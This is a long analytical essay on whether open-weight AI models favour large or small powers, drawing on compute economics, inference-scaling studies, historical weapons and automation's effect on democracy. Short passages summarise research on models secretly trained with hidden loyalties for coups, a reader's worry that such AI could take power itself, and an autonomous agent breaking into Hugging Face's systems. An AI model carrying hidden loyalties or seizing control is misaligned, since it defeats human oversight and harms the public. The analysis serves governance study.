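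A $2,000 graphics card running Qwen3-30B can produce about 180 tokens a second, or 15.6 million a day, according to Pan and colleagues. Matching DeepSeek's output on the day for which it reported figures would take nearly 11,000 such cards. There are far more gaming computers than that, so home users together have a lot of computing power. But each computer can run only a small model, and nobody can easily direct them all at one task.

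### Who can cut it off

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that most cloud providers are American and must follow American rules. It recommends that the United States keep foreign developers renting from these companies, because developers who build their own data centres are harder to supervise. This gives foreign governments good reason to worry about renting. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that export controls, sanctions and the concentration of platforms have already shown that outsiders can restrict access to computing power.

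A data centre at home may give a country less independence than it seems to. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) stresses that control depends on who owns the machines and where the parts come from, as well as where the building stands. A foreign owner can shut the data centre down, and a local owner may be unable to buy replacement chips.

Smugglers get some chips past export controls. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. Smuggling on that scale could supply enough chips to run many copies of a free model, but nowhere near the millions of H100s that Google has.

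Grogan argues that open weights suit governments because no vendor can withdraw them. In February 2026 the American government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Grogan sees as a sign that the government would not let private companies decide how it could use AI. He is right that a government can keep the weights for as long as it likes, but its access to the chips that run them is less secure. Chips it owns will work until they wear out, whereas it can lose rented ones the day the provider withdraws them.

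Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* describes three kinds of concentration. Development is concentrated if a few organizations build the leading models, service provision if a few companies host them, and control if a few people decide what AI systems do. Barnett thought development was becoming concentrated and service provision probably was too. Control seemed more widely spread, because so many users were telling the models what to do.

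A commenter objected that control depends on who owns the software and the machines, since a company that owns either can cut everyone else off. Barnett replied that a host such as Amazon needs its customers' money and could not use all its servers itself, and that contracts and laws can limit what it does. He accepted that the government might turn out to have had control all along, because it could nationalize AI.

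His reply is convincing in ordinary business but less so in wartime. British shipyards depended on foreign customers too, and in August 1914 the British government still took the Ottomans' battleships.

Publishing a model's weights stops any one company from denying a customer access, because the customer can go to another host. Dozens of competing hosts are unlikely to all refuse the same customer unless a government orders them to, but most of them are in one country, and its government could give that order. So open weights do more to prevent power within a state from concentrating in a single AI company than to prevent a few states from gaining power over the rest.

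## Whether running more copies of a model brings more power

Suppose two countries download the same open model, but one can run ten times as many copies as the other. Small users can rent computing power and pay nearly the same price per token as large users, so premise (3) depends mostly on how much more a country can achieve with the extra computing power.

### Trying the same task again

The simplest use of extra computing power is to repeat a task until an attempt works. As with missiles aimed at a city, one success may be enough. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

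1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If each independent attempt at a task has a 1 per cent chance of success, a country that can make 100 attempts succeeds 63 per cent of the time, and one that can make 1,000 almost always does. If the chance is 50 per cent, ten attempts are almost always enough, and the larger country gains almost nothing from making more. Running more copies therefore helps on hard tasks but matters little on easy ones, unless there are more easy tasks than the smaller country can get through. For example, a country that wants to translate every message it intercepts can translate ten times as many with ten times the copies.

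Even on the hardest task, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the chance of success by at most ten. Numbers therefore help less than they do under Lanchester's square law. The same is true in a race. If both countries are looking for the same well-hidden software flaw, each attempt is equally likely to find it first. The larger country makes ten of every eleven attempts, so its odds of winning are 10 to 1, which corresponds to a decisiveness of 1 in the contest formula.

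Tasks with several hard steps are an exception. Suppose an attack requires finding three separate flaws, and each attempt to find one has a 1 per cent chance of success. With ten attempts at each flaw, the attacker finds all three 0.09 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts at each, the attacker finds all three 25 per cent of the time. Ten times as many attempts therefore make success nearly 300 times as likely, provided the attacker can tell when each step has worked.

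### Checking answers, and shared blind spots

Running a model a thousand times is of little use to someone who cannot recognize a right answer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are right, and a checker passes every right answer but also one in a hundred wrong ones. The user is left with ten right answers and about ten wrong ones. Ten times as many attempts would produce a list ten times as long, and about half of it would still be wrong. Repetition therefore works best where checking is easy and reliable, such as testing whether a program runs or crashes.

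The formula also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the chance that the next one will succeed. Copies of a model have the same parameters, so they may all miss the same idea. At the extreme, a model might solve 1 per cent of problems every time and the rest never. Its average success rate would be 1 per cent, but a thousand attempts at each problem would solve no more of them than a single attempt.

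An older maths test suggests that real models fall somewhere in between. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of GPT-5 and other models of its time. Together, the runs solved 57 per cent of the 290 problems, and Epoch AI expected the total to level off below 70 per cent with further runs. OpenAI says that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

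### What larger budgets have achieved

A user can also let each attempt run for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two universities, tested this on six leading models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models attempted five sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics and medicine. The study also drew on two cybersecurity evaluations covering ten models.

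AISI found that success in its cybersecurity tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, using ten times as many tokens adds about 17, and gaining another 17 requires another tenfold increase. A larger country that uses ten times as many tokens as a smaller one therefore gets a steady lead, but far less than ten times the success rate.

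That margin can still include tasks the smaller country cannot do at all. According to AISI, about 8 per cent of the narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. In its tests on simulated networks, AISI used up to 100 million tokens and expected performance to keep improving beyond that. The samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, but The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that newer models also gained more from large budgets. If that continues, extra computing power will help more with each generation of models.

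Small models may not use a large token budget as well as larger models do. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two open models with 32 billion parameters between 500 and 16,000 tokens to reason about each of 60 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. Someone running a model of this size at home would do better to stop it at that point and start a new attempt.

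Dividing a job among many agents (copies of a model that use tools and work through a task by themselves) can improve or worsen the result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same token budget. Teams with a coordinator did about 80 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

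### Sixty-eight open problems

Unsolved mathematics is close to an ideal case for running a model many times, because the problems are hard and a computer can check the proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable proofs.

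Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. The table shows Astra's results across all attempts.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
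| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 | – |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the benchmark run, and solved two and a half times as many problems as the benchmark score counted. Some of the money went on solving the same problems again. The benchmark run also gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget, because OpenAI had not yet published its prices (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Astra solved problem 1 in that run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed this solution from the score afterwards. The later attempts therefore added only two problems to those solved in the benchmark run.

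The results also show that the chance of success varied widely between problems. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on five problems and in none of 172 on the others. Those failures don't prove that Astra can't solve the other problems, since all 172 attempts would fail about 18 per cent of the time if each had a 1 per cent chance of success. A thousand more attempts might solve several of these problems or none.

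Repeated disproofs of the same problem did not always use different arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the two disproofs of problem 1 used essentially the same argument and that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three different ones. They conclude that spending more produces more results, and they call for a systematic test of how many more.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The Next Web reports that an unreleased OpenAI model produced the proofs. A better model seems to have achieved more than extra runs of Astra did. But OpenAI may also have used far more computing power on each problem, so it is hard to separate the effect of the better model from the effect of more computing power.

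### When people become the bottleneck

A proof in Lean is finished once the software accepts it, but most work has further stages, and people still do many of them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, and estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools.

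| What they counted | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Commits (recorded batches of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the extra apps were of poor quality, or people had not yet found them.

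Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort.) Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by A while human effort stays the same. The output of the next stage then grows by a factor of:

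[θ / A³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output grows when the amount of code grows by 1 per cent, before a shortage of human effort starts to limit output. If θ is a half, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by about 26 per cent. A company that ran ten times as many copies of a model would therefore be barely ahead of one that only doubled its copies.

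The two groups of developers may have differed in ways the comparison missed, and software may not resemble other work. But *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found similar pressure on the people who check code at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI, measured by merged pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues approve and add to the software). The study examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

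Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one of the company's AI tools rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. If the spending caused all of that increase, each doubling of spending brought about 13 per cent more pull requests. The researchers could not randomize who used AI or how much, and their main estimate attributes a smaller increase to AI, by a factor of 1.46.

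These studies count against premise (3) as long as the work needs people, but they do not show that it always will. At the same company, the share of pull requests that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The share reversed is a coarse measure of quality, but if AI can also do the reviewing, more copies can relieve the review bottleneck they create.

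In cybersecurity, both attackers and defenders face bottlenecks. Mozilla says that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that as possible flaws become easier to find, the bottleneck shifts to confirming them and to writing and releasing patches. A defender running ten times as many copies as an attacker will usually find a given flaw first, but its users are exposed until they install the fix.

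Attackers cannot turn every flaw into a working attack either. In 2024 one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for ways to break into iPhones that Apple did not know about. That price was for a reliable and exclusive method rather than just a bug. Attackers also have cheaper methods. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20 per cent of breaches, and slightly more often through stolen login details.

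### Ord on the cost of running a model

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considered what follows if progress comes mainly from running models for longer. Companies had already begun to train models to reason at length before answering. Ord suggested as a rule of thumb that using ten times as much compute to run a model improves it about as much as using five times as much to train it.

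Publishing a model saves its users the cost of training but not of inference, so Ord expected open weights to matter less if performance depended more on inference. He also expected richer users to get better answers in that case. He compared the earlier situation, in which rich and poor users got answers of the same quality, to Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum drink the same Coke. By early 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times as much for the version of its service that used the most inference compute.

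Longer reasoning also uses more computing power. If each task needs 100 times as much, the same data centre can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. A large actor therefore has to choose between running many ordinary copies and running a few that work much longer, while a small actor may have enough chips for only a few ordinary copies.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, later softened the claim about open weights, saying that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce their benefits and risks. He also made an exception for small actors who need excellent results on only a few tasks, such as finding information about a biological weapon. They can spend heavily on those tasks and get more out of a model than its developer's ordinary users do. A modest quantity may be enough for a narrow purpose, as with a small nuclear arsenal.

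Training is a fixed cost, which favours the AI company with the most customers. If companies instead spend most of their money on answering requests, that advantage shrinks, and Ord thought there might be more room for smaller companies.

### Using a shared model to build a better private one

Developers can also use computing power to make the next model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's DeepMind that learned to play the board game Go without studying human games. It started with a model that could suggest moves and estimate who was winning. A search program ran this model thousands of times before choosing a move. Together they played much better than the model alone, but more slowly. DeepMind had this combined player play 25,000 games against itself, then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved model could play better without the search,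 and better still with it, so DeepMind repeated the process.

A laboratory could try something similar with a free model. It could run the model a thousand times on each of a million mathematics and programming problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the model on them. If this worked, the new model might solve on its first attempt some problems that used to take a thousand. People with a single graphics card could still run the original, but they could not afford to repeat the process at that scale, and the laboratory would not have to publish the new model.

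Such a laboratory could gain more than proportionately, since a better model makes each copy more useful. Others could make up only part of the difference by running the old model more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that matching a model trained with ten times the compute takes about 25 times the inference compute. It also finds that performance eventually levels off as inference compute increases, and that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget.

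It is less clear how far this process can continue. A game of Go has a definite winner, and a computer can check a proof, but it is harder to tell which of two military plans or political speeches is better. Early results were also mixed. Ord notes that xAI reportedly spent about as much computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for Grok 4 as on its initial training, without much apparent improvement. This is evidence from only one model, in 2025.

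Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). If two countries grow at 3 per cent a year, the ratio between their economies stays the same. But if AI and robots can replace human workers, a larger economy can build more of them and do more research, so growth may speed up as the economy expands. The leading country would then pull further ahead, and might eventually produce more than all the others combined without conquering anyone.

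A lead in time that hardly matters today could become decisive if growth accelerated enough. If two countries follow the same growth path and one is a year ahead, its economy is only 7 per cent larger than its rival's while economies double every ten years. It would be twice as large if economies doubled every year, and sixteen times as large if they doubled every three months.

The rival may not stay a year behind. If it copies the leader's technology and cuts the gap to three months, the leader's economy would be only twice as large, even if both economies double every three months. Published models could help the rival catch up, although it would still need chips, power stations and robot factories. The leader could also depend on imported chips or minerals, which other countries could withhold.

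Growth may not accelerate. Mines and power stations take time to build, and if extra AI workers can't easily make up for a shortage of them, they could limit growth much as reviewers limited the output of software. Other governments could respond before the gap became large, by pooling their resources or threatening the leader. A few dozen nuclear warheads might protect them from invasion, but would not by themselves stop the leader's economy from growing.

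## How AI models differ from guns, railways and battleships

AI models differ from earlier military technologies in ways that affect each premise of the argument that widely available weapons can favour large powers. The table gives the likely effect of each difference on the concentration of power.

| Difference | Premise or step | Concentration becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies cost almost nothing and are identical | (1) | Less likely, unless numbers decide the contest |
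| A release reaches the world in a day | (1) | Less likely |
| The price of a given capability falls fast | (4) | Less likely for tasks of fixed difficulty |
| A model can do the work of planners and engineers | (2) | Less likely, if a modest number is enough |
| AI may replace soldiers, police and workers | (5) | More likely within states |
| Developers can stop publishing weights | (1) | More likely |
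| Private companies own most of the computing power | (3) | Unclear |
| One model has civilian and military uses | (2) | Unclear |

### Free and identical copies

A gun founder needed metal, fuel and a lot of practice to copy a cannon. Gilli and Gilli argue that copying modern weapons takes even more experience. A model's weights already contain what it learned in training, so a copy works as well as the original on the same hardware and software. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) contrasts weights, which any number of people can use at once, with drones, each of which someone has to build, supply, fly and maintain.

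This strengthens premise (1), but it also removes one of the main ways a small power can beat a large one, which is to have better soldiers or weapons. If both sides run the same model, neither has better copies, so the side with more copies has the advantage. The smaller side can still have better data or use the model more skilfully. But Biddle's point that a large state does not automatically train its soldiers better than a small one applies less when neither has to train the model.

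Identical copies of a popular model also share its flaws. An attacker who finds a way to mislead one copy may be able to mislead all of them, and a state with more computing power can search more extensively for such flaws.

### The speed of release

Gunpowder took centuries to reach Europe from China, and European gunmakers then needed about 150 years to make siege guns that travelled easily with an army. By contrast, people around the world can download an AI model on the day its developer publishes it. Developers have also shortened the wait before publication, at least in the five cases that Commey compares. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day each model was announced, and Kimi K3's came out eleven days after its announcement.

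Not everyone who can download a model can use it at once. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. In one version of Commey's model, attackers and defenders get an AI model's weights on the same day but put them to use at different speeds. Immediate release is then better than giving selected defenders a head start only if defenders in general are quicker than sophisticated attackers. A large state with data centres and engineers ready may similarly gain more in the first months after a release than a small state that still has to find them.

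### Falling prices

Gomes cites two estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper to run. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model that performs as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance, and that about 40-fold was typical for mid-level performance. French gunmakers took 322 years to cut the resources needed for a cannon to about a seventh. AI prices would fall that far in about six months at 40-fold a year, and in less than eleven months at 9-fold a year.

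However, these are prices per token, which can greatly overstate how fast the cost of finished work is falling, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. If the price of a token falls 40-fold but the model writes 20 times as many tokens, the cost of the task only halves.

AISI's July 2026 figures, which Commey reports, come closer to the price of a whole task. A 100-million-token attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $10,000 would buy about 118 attempts with Opus or 8,400 with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may succeed less often. The figures use advertised prices and exclude the attackers' wages. They also compare models at one time, so they do not show how fast the price of an attempt is falling.

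Falling prices weaken premise (4) mainly for tasks of fixed difficulty, because in a direct contest a richer rival can also run more copies of a model. Gomes adds that the price of running models has fallen more steeply than the price of training them. A country that buys cheap answers from a foreign company may need fewer chips of its own, but it then depends on that company.

### A model that supplies its own complement

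Brazil could buy a dreadnought but had too few trained engineers to maintain it. France had good railways in 1870 but lacked a staff of planners like Prussia's. An AI model might do some of this work itself, by designing equipment, planning supplies or explaining how to maintain a machine. This could weaken premise (2), because the technology would supply some of the expertise needed to use it.

Hugging Face's response to a cyberattack in July 2026 is a limited example. After an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems, staff used other agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events and identify the affected login details. Commercial models rejected the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records away from outside companies. Commey notes that nobody compared this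 with a similar investigation without GLM 5.2, so we do not know how much it helped. Hugging Face also had experts who could direct the agents, and many small organizations do not.

Large powers get the same help from AI models. Suppose a small state has 10 military planners and a large one has 1,000. If each adds 500 AI planners as good as the human ones, the large state's advantage falls from 100 to 1 to about 3 to 1. But if the large state can run 50,000 AI planners, its advantage returns to 100 to 1. The small state still gains if 510 planners are enough to plan everything it needs. Even then, better planning cannot replace chips the state has no way to buy, or make people willing to pay taxes.

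### Power without many people's cooperation

The crews of Brazil's dreadnoughts could threaten their government because it needed them to sail the ships. If AI and robots can fight, police and produce goods, rulers may need far fewer people to cooperate. Power could then become more concentrated within states, even if every state has the same models.

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) thinks democracy will probably decline over the next several centuries. He starts from a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when they fear voters' policies less or a revolt more. Industrialization had both effects. Factories are harder to divide up than landed estates, so their owners had less to fear from redistribution, and they benefited from public schools that trained their workers. Crowds in growing cities and soldiers in mass armies made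 revolts more dangerous.

Automation could undo these changes. People without work would depend on welfare payments and might demand more redistribution, while elites would gain little from educating them. People could no longer pressure governments by striking or refusing to serve in the army, and governments might use machines to suppress protests.

Garfinkel also notes that states have existed for about five thousand years, while democracy has been common for only the last two hundred. One reader objected that he had not counted how often trends of that length last or reverse, and Garfinkel agreed that a rough database would be useful. He accepts that theories of why democracy spread are very hard to confirm, so his forecast is based on a plausible mechanism and a short historical record.

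*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) warns that AI could have an effect like the "resource curse". One explanation of that curse is that some states with a lot of oil or minerals neglect their people because they do not depend on them for taxes. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have the same reason to stop investing in people. They think the effect could be stronger than with oil, because oil can run out and a state that exports it still needs people as soldiers and officials.

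But oil states have not all turned out the same way. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers decide policy partly by what threatens their hold on power. If so, rulers with oil revenue can still have a reason to spend on the public, to protect their hold on power, and automated police could remove that reason.

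One reader of the online version of *The Intelligence Curse* did not believe the standard account of the resource curse. Another argued that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape human control, making unemployment a minor worry.

One of Drago and Laine's remedies is to give ordinary people access to AI. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also proposes making AI available to everyone. Open weights would help with this, and people could use a free model to earn a living or organize a campaign. But a free model does not make the government need their work, taxes or military service.

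*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and finds little support for the idea that armed citizens produced them. Across countries, democracy has little correlation with a heavily armed population. Libyans had 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. This counts against Orwell's view that cheap weapons protect ordinary people. The review finds more support for the view that elites gave up power because they needed soldiers and educated workers. However, the review concentrates on transitions that leaders started or assisted, so it may understate what armed revolts achieved.

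### Coups with fewer people

A coup usually needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could reduce that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. People at an AI company could secretly train models to serve them, and those models might end up in other organizations, including the army. Or a few people could have exclusive access to a much better model and use it to plan, persuade and attack computer systems.

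Open weights help most when the danger is that people plotting to seize power have exclusive access to capable models, since rivals and the public would have them too. They help less if the plotters keep their best model private or can run far more copies than others can. Outsiders can also test a published model for secret loyalties, but they may miss some, and every downloaded copy would contain any loyalty they missed.

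A reader of *AI-enabled coups* replied that such a coup would also make it easier for the AI systems themselves to take power. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize control, and could not easily have other people supervise those systems at the same time. This risk might deter plotters who recognize it.

All these arguments depend on machines being able to do most of a state's coercion. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay doubts that they can do this in war. Commercial AI benefits from institutions that war may not provide, and the uncertainty of security competition has often frustrated ambitious plans for military automation. Routine policing may be easier to automate than war, because a government can control its own records, cameras and rules. Rulers might therefore need fewer police well before they can do without soldiers.

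### When developers stop publishing

Nobody could stop people from passing on the recipe for gunpowder. AI developers can keep their next model private, although they cannot recall earlier models that people have already downloaded. So even if premise (1) holds for current models, it may not hold for future ones.

Commey explains that developers have commercial reasons both to keep a model closed and to publish its weights. Selling access to a closed model protects subscription income and gives the company data about how people use it. Publishing the weights can undercut a competitor or make the model a standard that other products build on. The company may not suffer when its decision harms others, so its own interests are a poor guide to what is best for everyone.

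Commey's model of the release decision starts from the fact that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. A state agency may be able to steal the weights, copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, or use a foreign model. If a group finds a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that it still lacks one after t years is:

e^(−λt)

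Commey's illustrative annual rates of finding a substitute for an unreleased model are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year without a release, 39 per cent of these attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 50 per cent of the defenders, so a release at the start would have made more difference to the defenders. But it would have made the most difference to opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the model.

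The same reasoning applies to large and small countries, though Commey does not compare them. A large state can probably train or steal a substitute for a withheld model sooner than a small state can, so withholding the model would widen the gap between them. If the small state can already get a good foreign model, withholding one more makes little difference.

Commey's model then weighs benefits against misuse and irreversible harm. Under its starting assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model first and publish it 1.72 years later. Immediate release with safeguards comes a close second, followed by permanent control and then release with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards is best in 44 per cent, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and release with minimal restrictions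 in 7 per cent.

These percentages depend on how widely Commey varies the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control is best in 8 per cent of cases when the ranges are narrow and in 32 per cent when they are wide. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, including how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes. The model is more useful for identifying what a developer needs to find out than for deciding what it should do.

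One country cannot easily end the open release of AI models by itself. As Commey points out, American export controls on chips may slow the training of Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. China's rules for domestic AI services do not let its government recall copies abroad. Power would become most concentrated if all the leading developers stopped releasing open models at about the same time.

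### Private owners and civilian uses

Governments paid for dreadnoughts out of taxes, even when private yards built them, whereas companies pay for most large data centres and expect to recover the cost from their customers. A state may therefore have a lot of computing power on its territory without collecting much tax, which makes fiscal capacity a less reliable guide to its strength. To use that computing power, however, the state still has to persuade or force the companies to cooperate.

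The American government has tried to limit its dependence on AI companies. Commey describes a memorandum of June 2026 that requires national-security agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling or substantially changing AI systems the agencies use for their missions. This would keep a company from blocking the army's use of AI, but it would also remove a possible check on a president who misused the army. Private ownership of AI models could therefore divide power between governments and companies, or concentrate it in whichever side wins the dispute over who controls the models.

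The same model can serve a hospital, a bank and an army. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, help a country most when it spreads them through its whole economy, which takes many engineers with ordinary skills. Inventing the technology or leading a new industry matters less, in his view. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States made wider use of machine tools and ended up with the stronger economy.

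On Ding's account, a country could gain a lot from AI that others invented, and publishing weights should make this easier. A large country has more firms that can use the weights, but it may not have enough skilled engineers to help those firms change how they work. Civilian customers help pay for data centres that an army may later use, which favours countries with big markets. Ding's evidence comes from technologies that took decades to spread, so it may apply less well if AI can do much of the engineers' work.

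### What a few historical cases can show

Writers usually discuss fortresses, railways and dreadnoughts because size seems to have mattered in those cases. Such examples can show how a widely available technology may favour large powers, and they can also disprove a general rule. Brazil's experience is enough to show that access to an advanced weapon does not guarantee military strength, and Ukraine's experience shows that a larger country does not always gain more from cheap weapons.

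Hand-picked cases cannot show how often each outcome occurs. Even a random sample of five weapons would be weak evidence. If exactly half of all weapons favoured large powers, at least four of the five would do so about 19 per cent of the time. The famous European cases are also connected, since states that had built up tax systems during the gunpowder wars later used them to pay for railways and battleships. They are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated cases.

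One past cause of economies of scale may have no counterpart in AI. Large states saved money on fortresses because they had less border relative to their size, but data centres have no similar geometric advantage. Gun foundries are a better comparison, because they spread a fixed cost over many guns, much as batching spreads a fixed cost over many requests to a model.

The choice of comparison can also decide the answer. People who compare model weights to the recipe for gunpowder will probably emphasize how easily they spread, while those who compare data centres to shipyards will emphasize who can afford them. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object to treating AI as a single thing, because the word covers many kinds of system with different uses and limits. For example, a program that recognizes tanks on a cheap drone's chip may spread much as the drone did,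 while a model that needs 64 expensive chips may have more in common with a dreadnought.

AI may be able to replace the people who use it, and this difference is the hardest to study through history. A musket needed someone to fire it, and a railway needed thousands of staff. Resource-rich states are the closest comparison for Garfinkel's forecast, but their rulers still needed soldiers and police.
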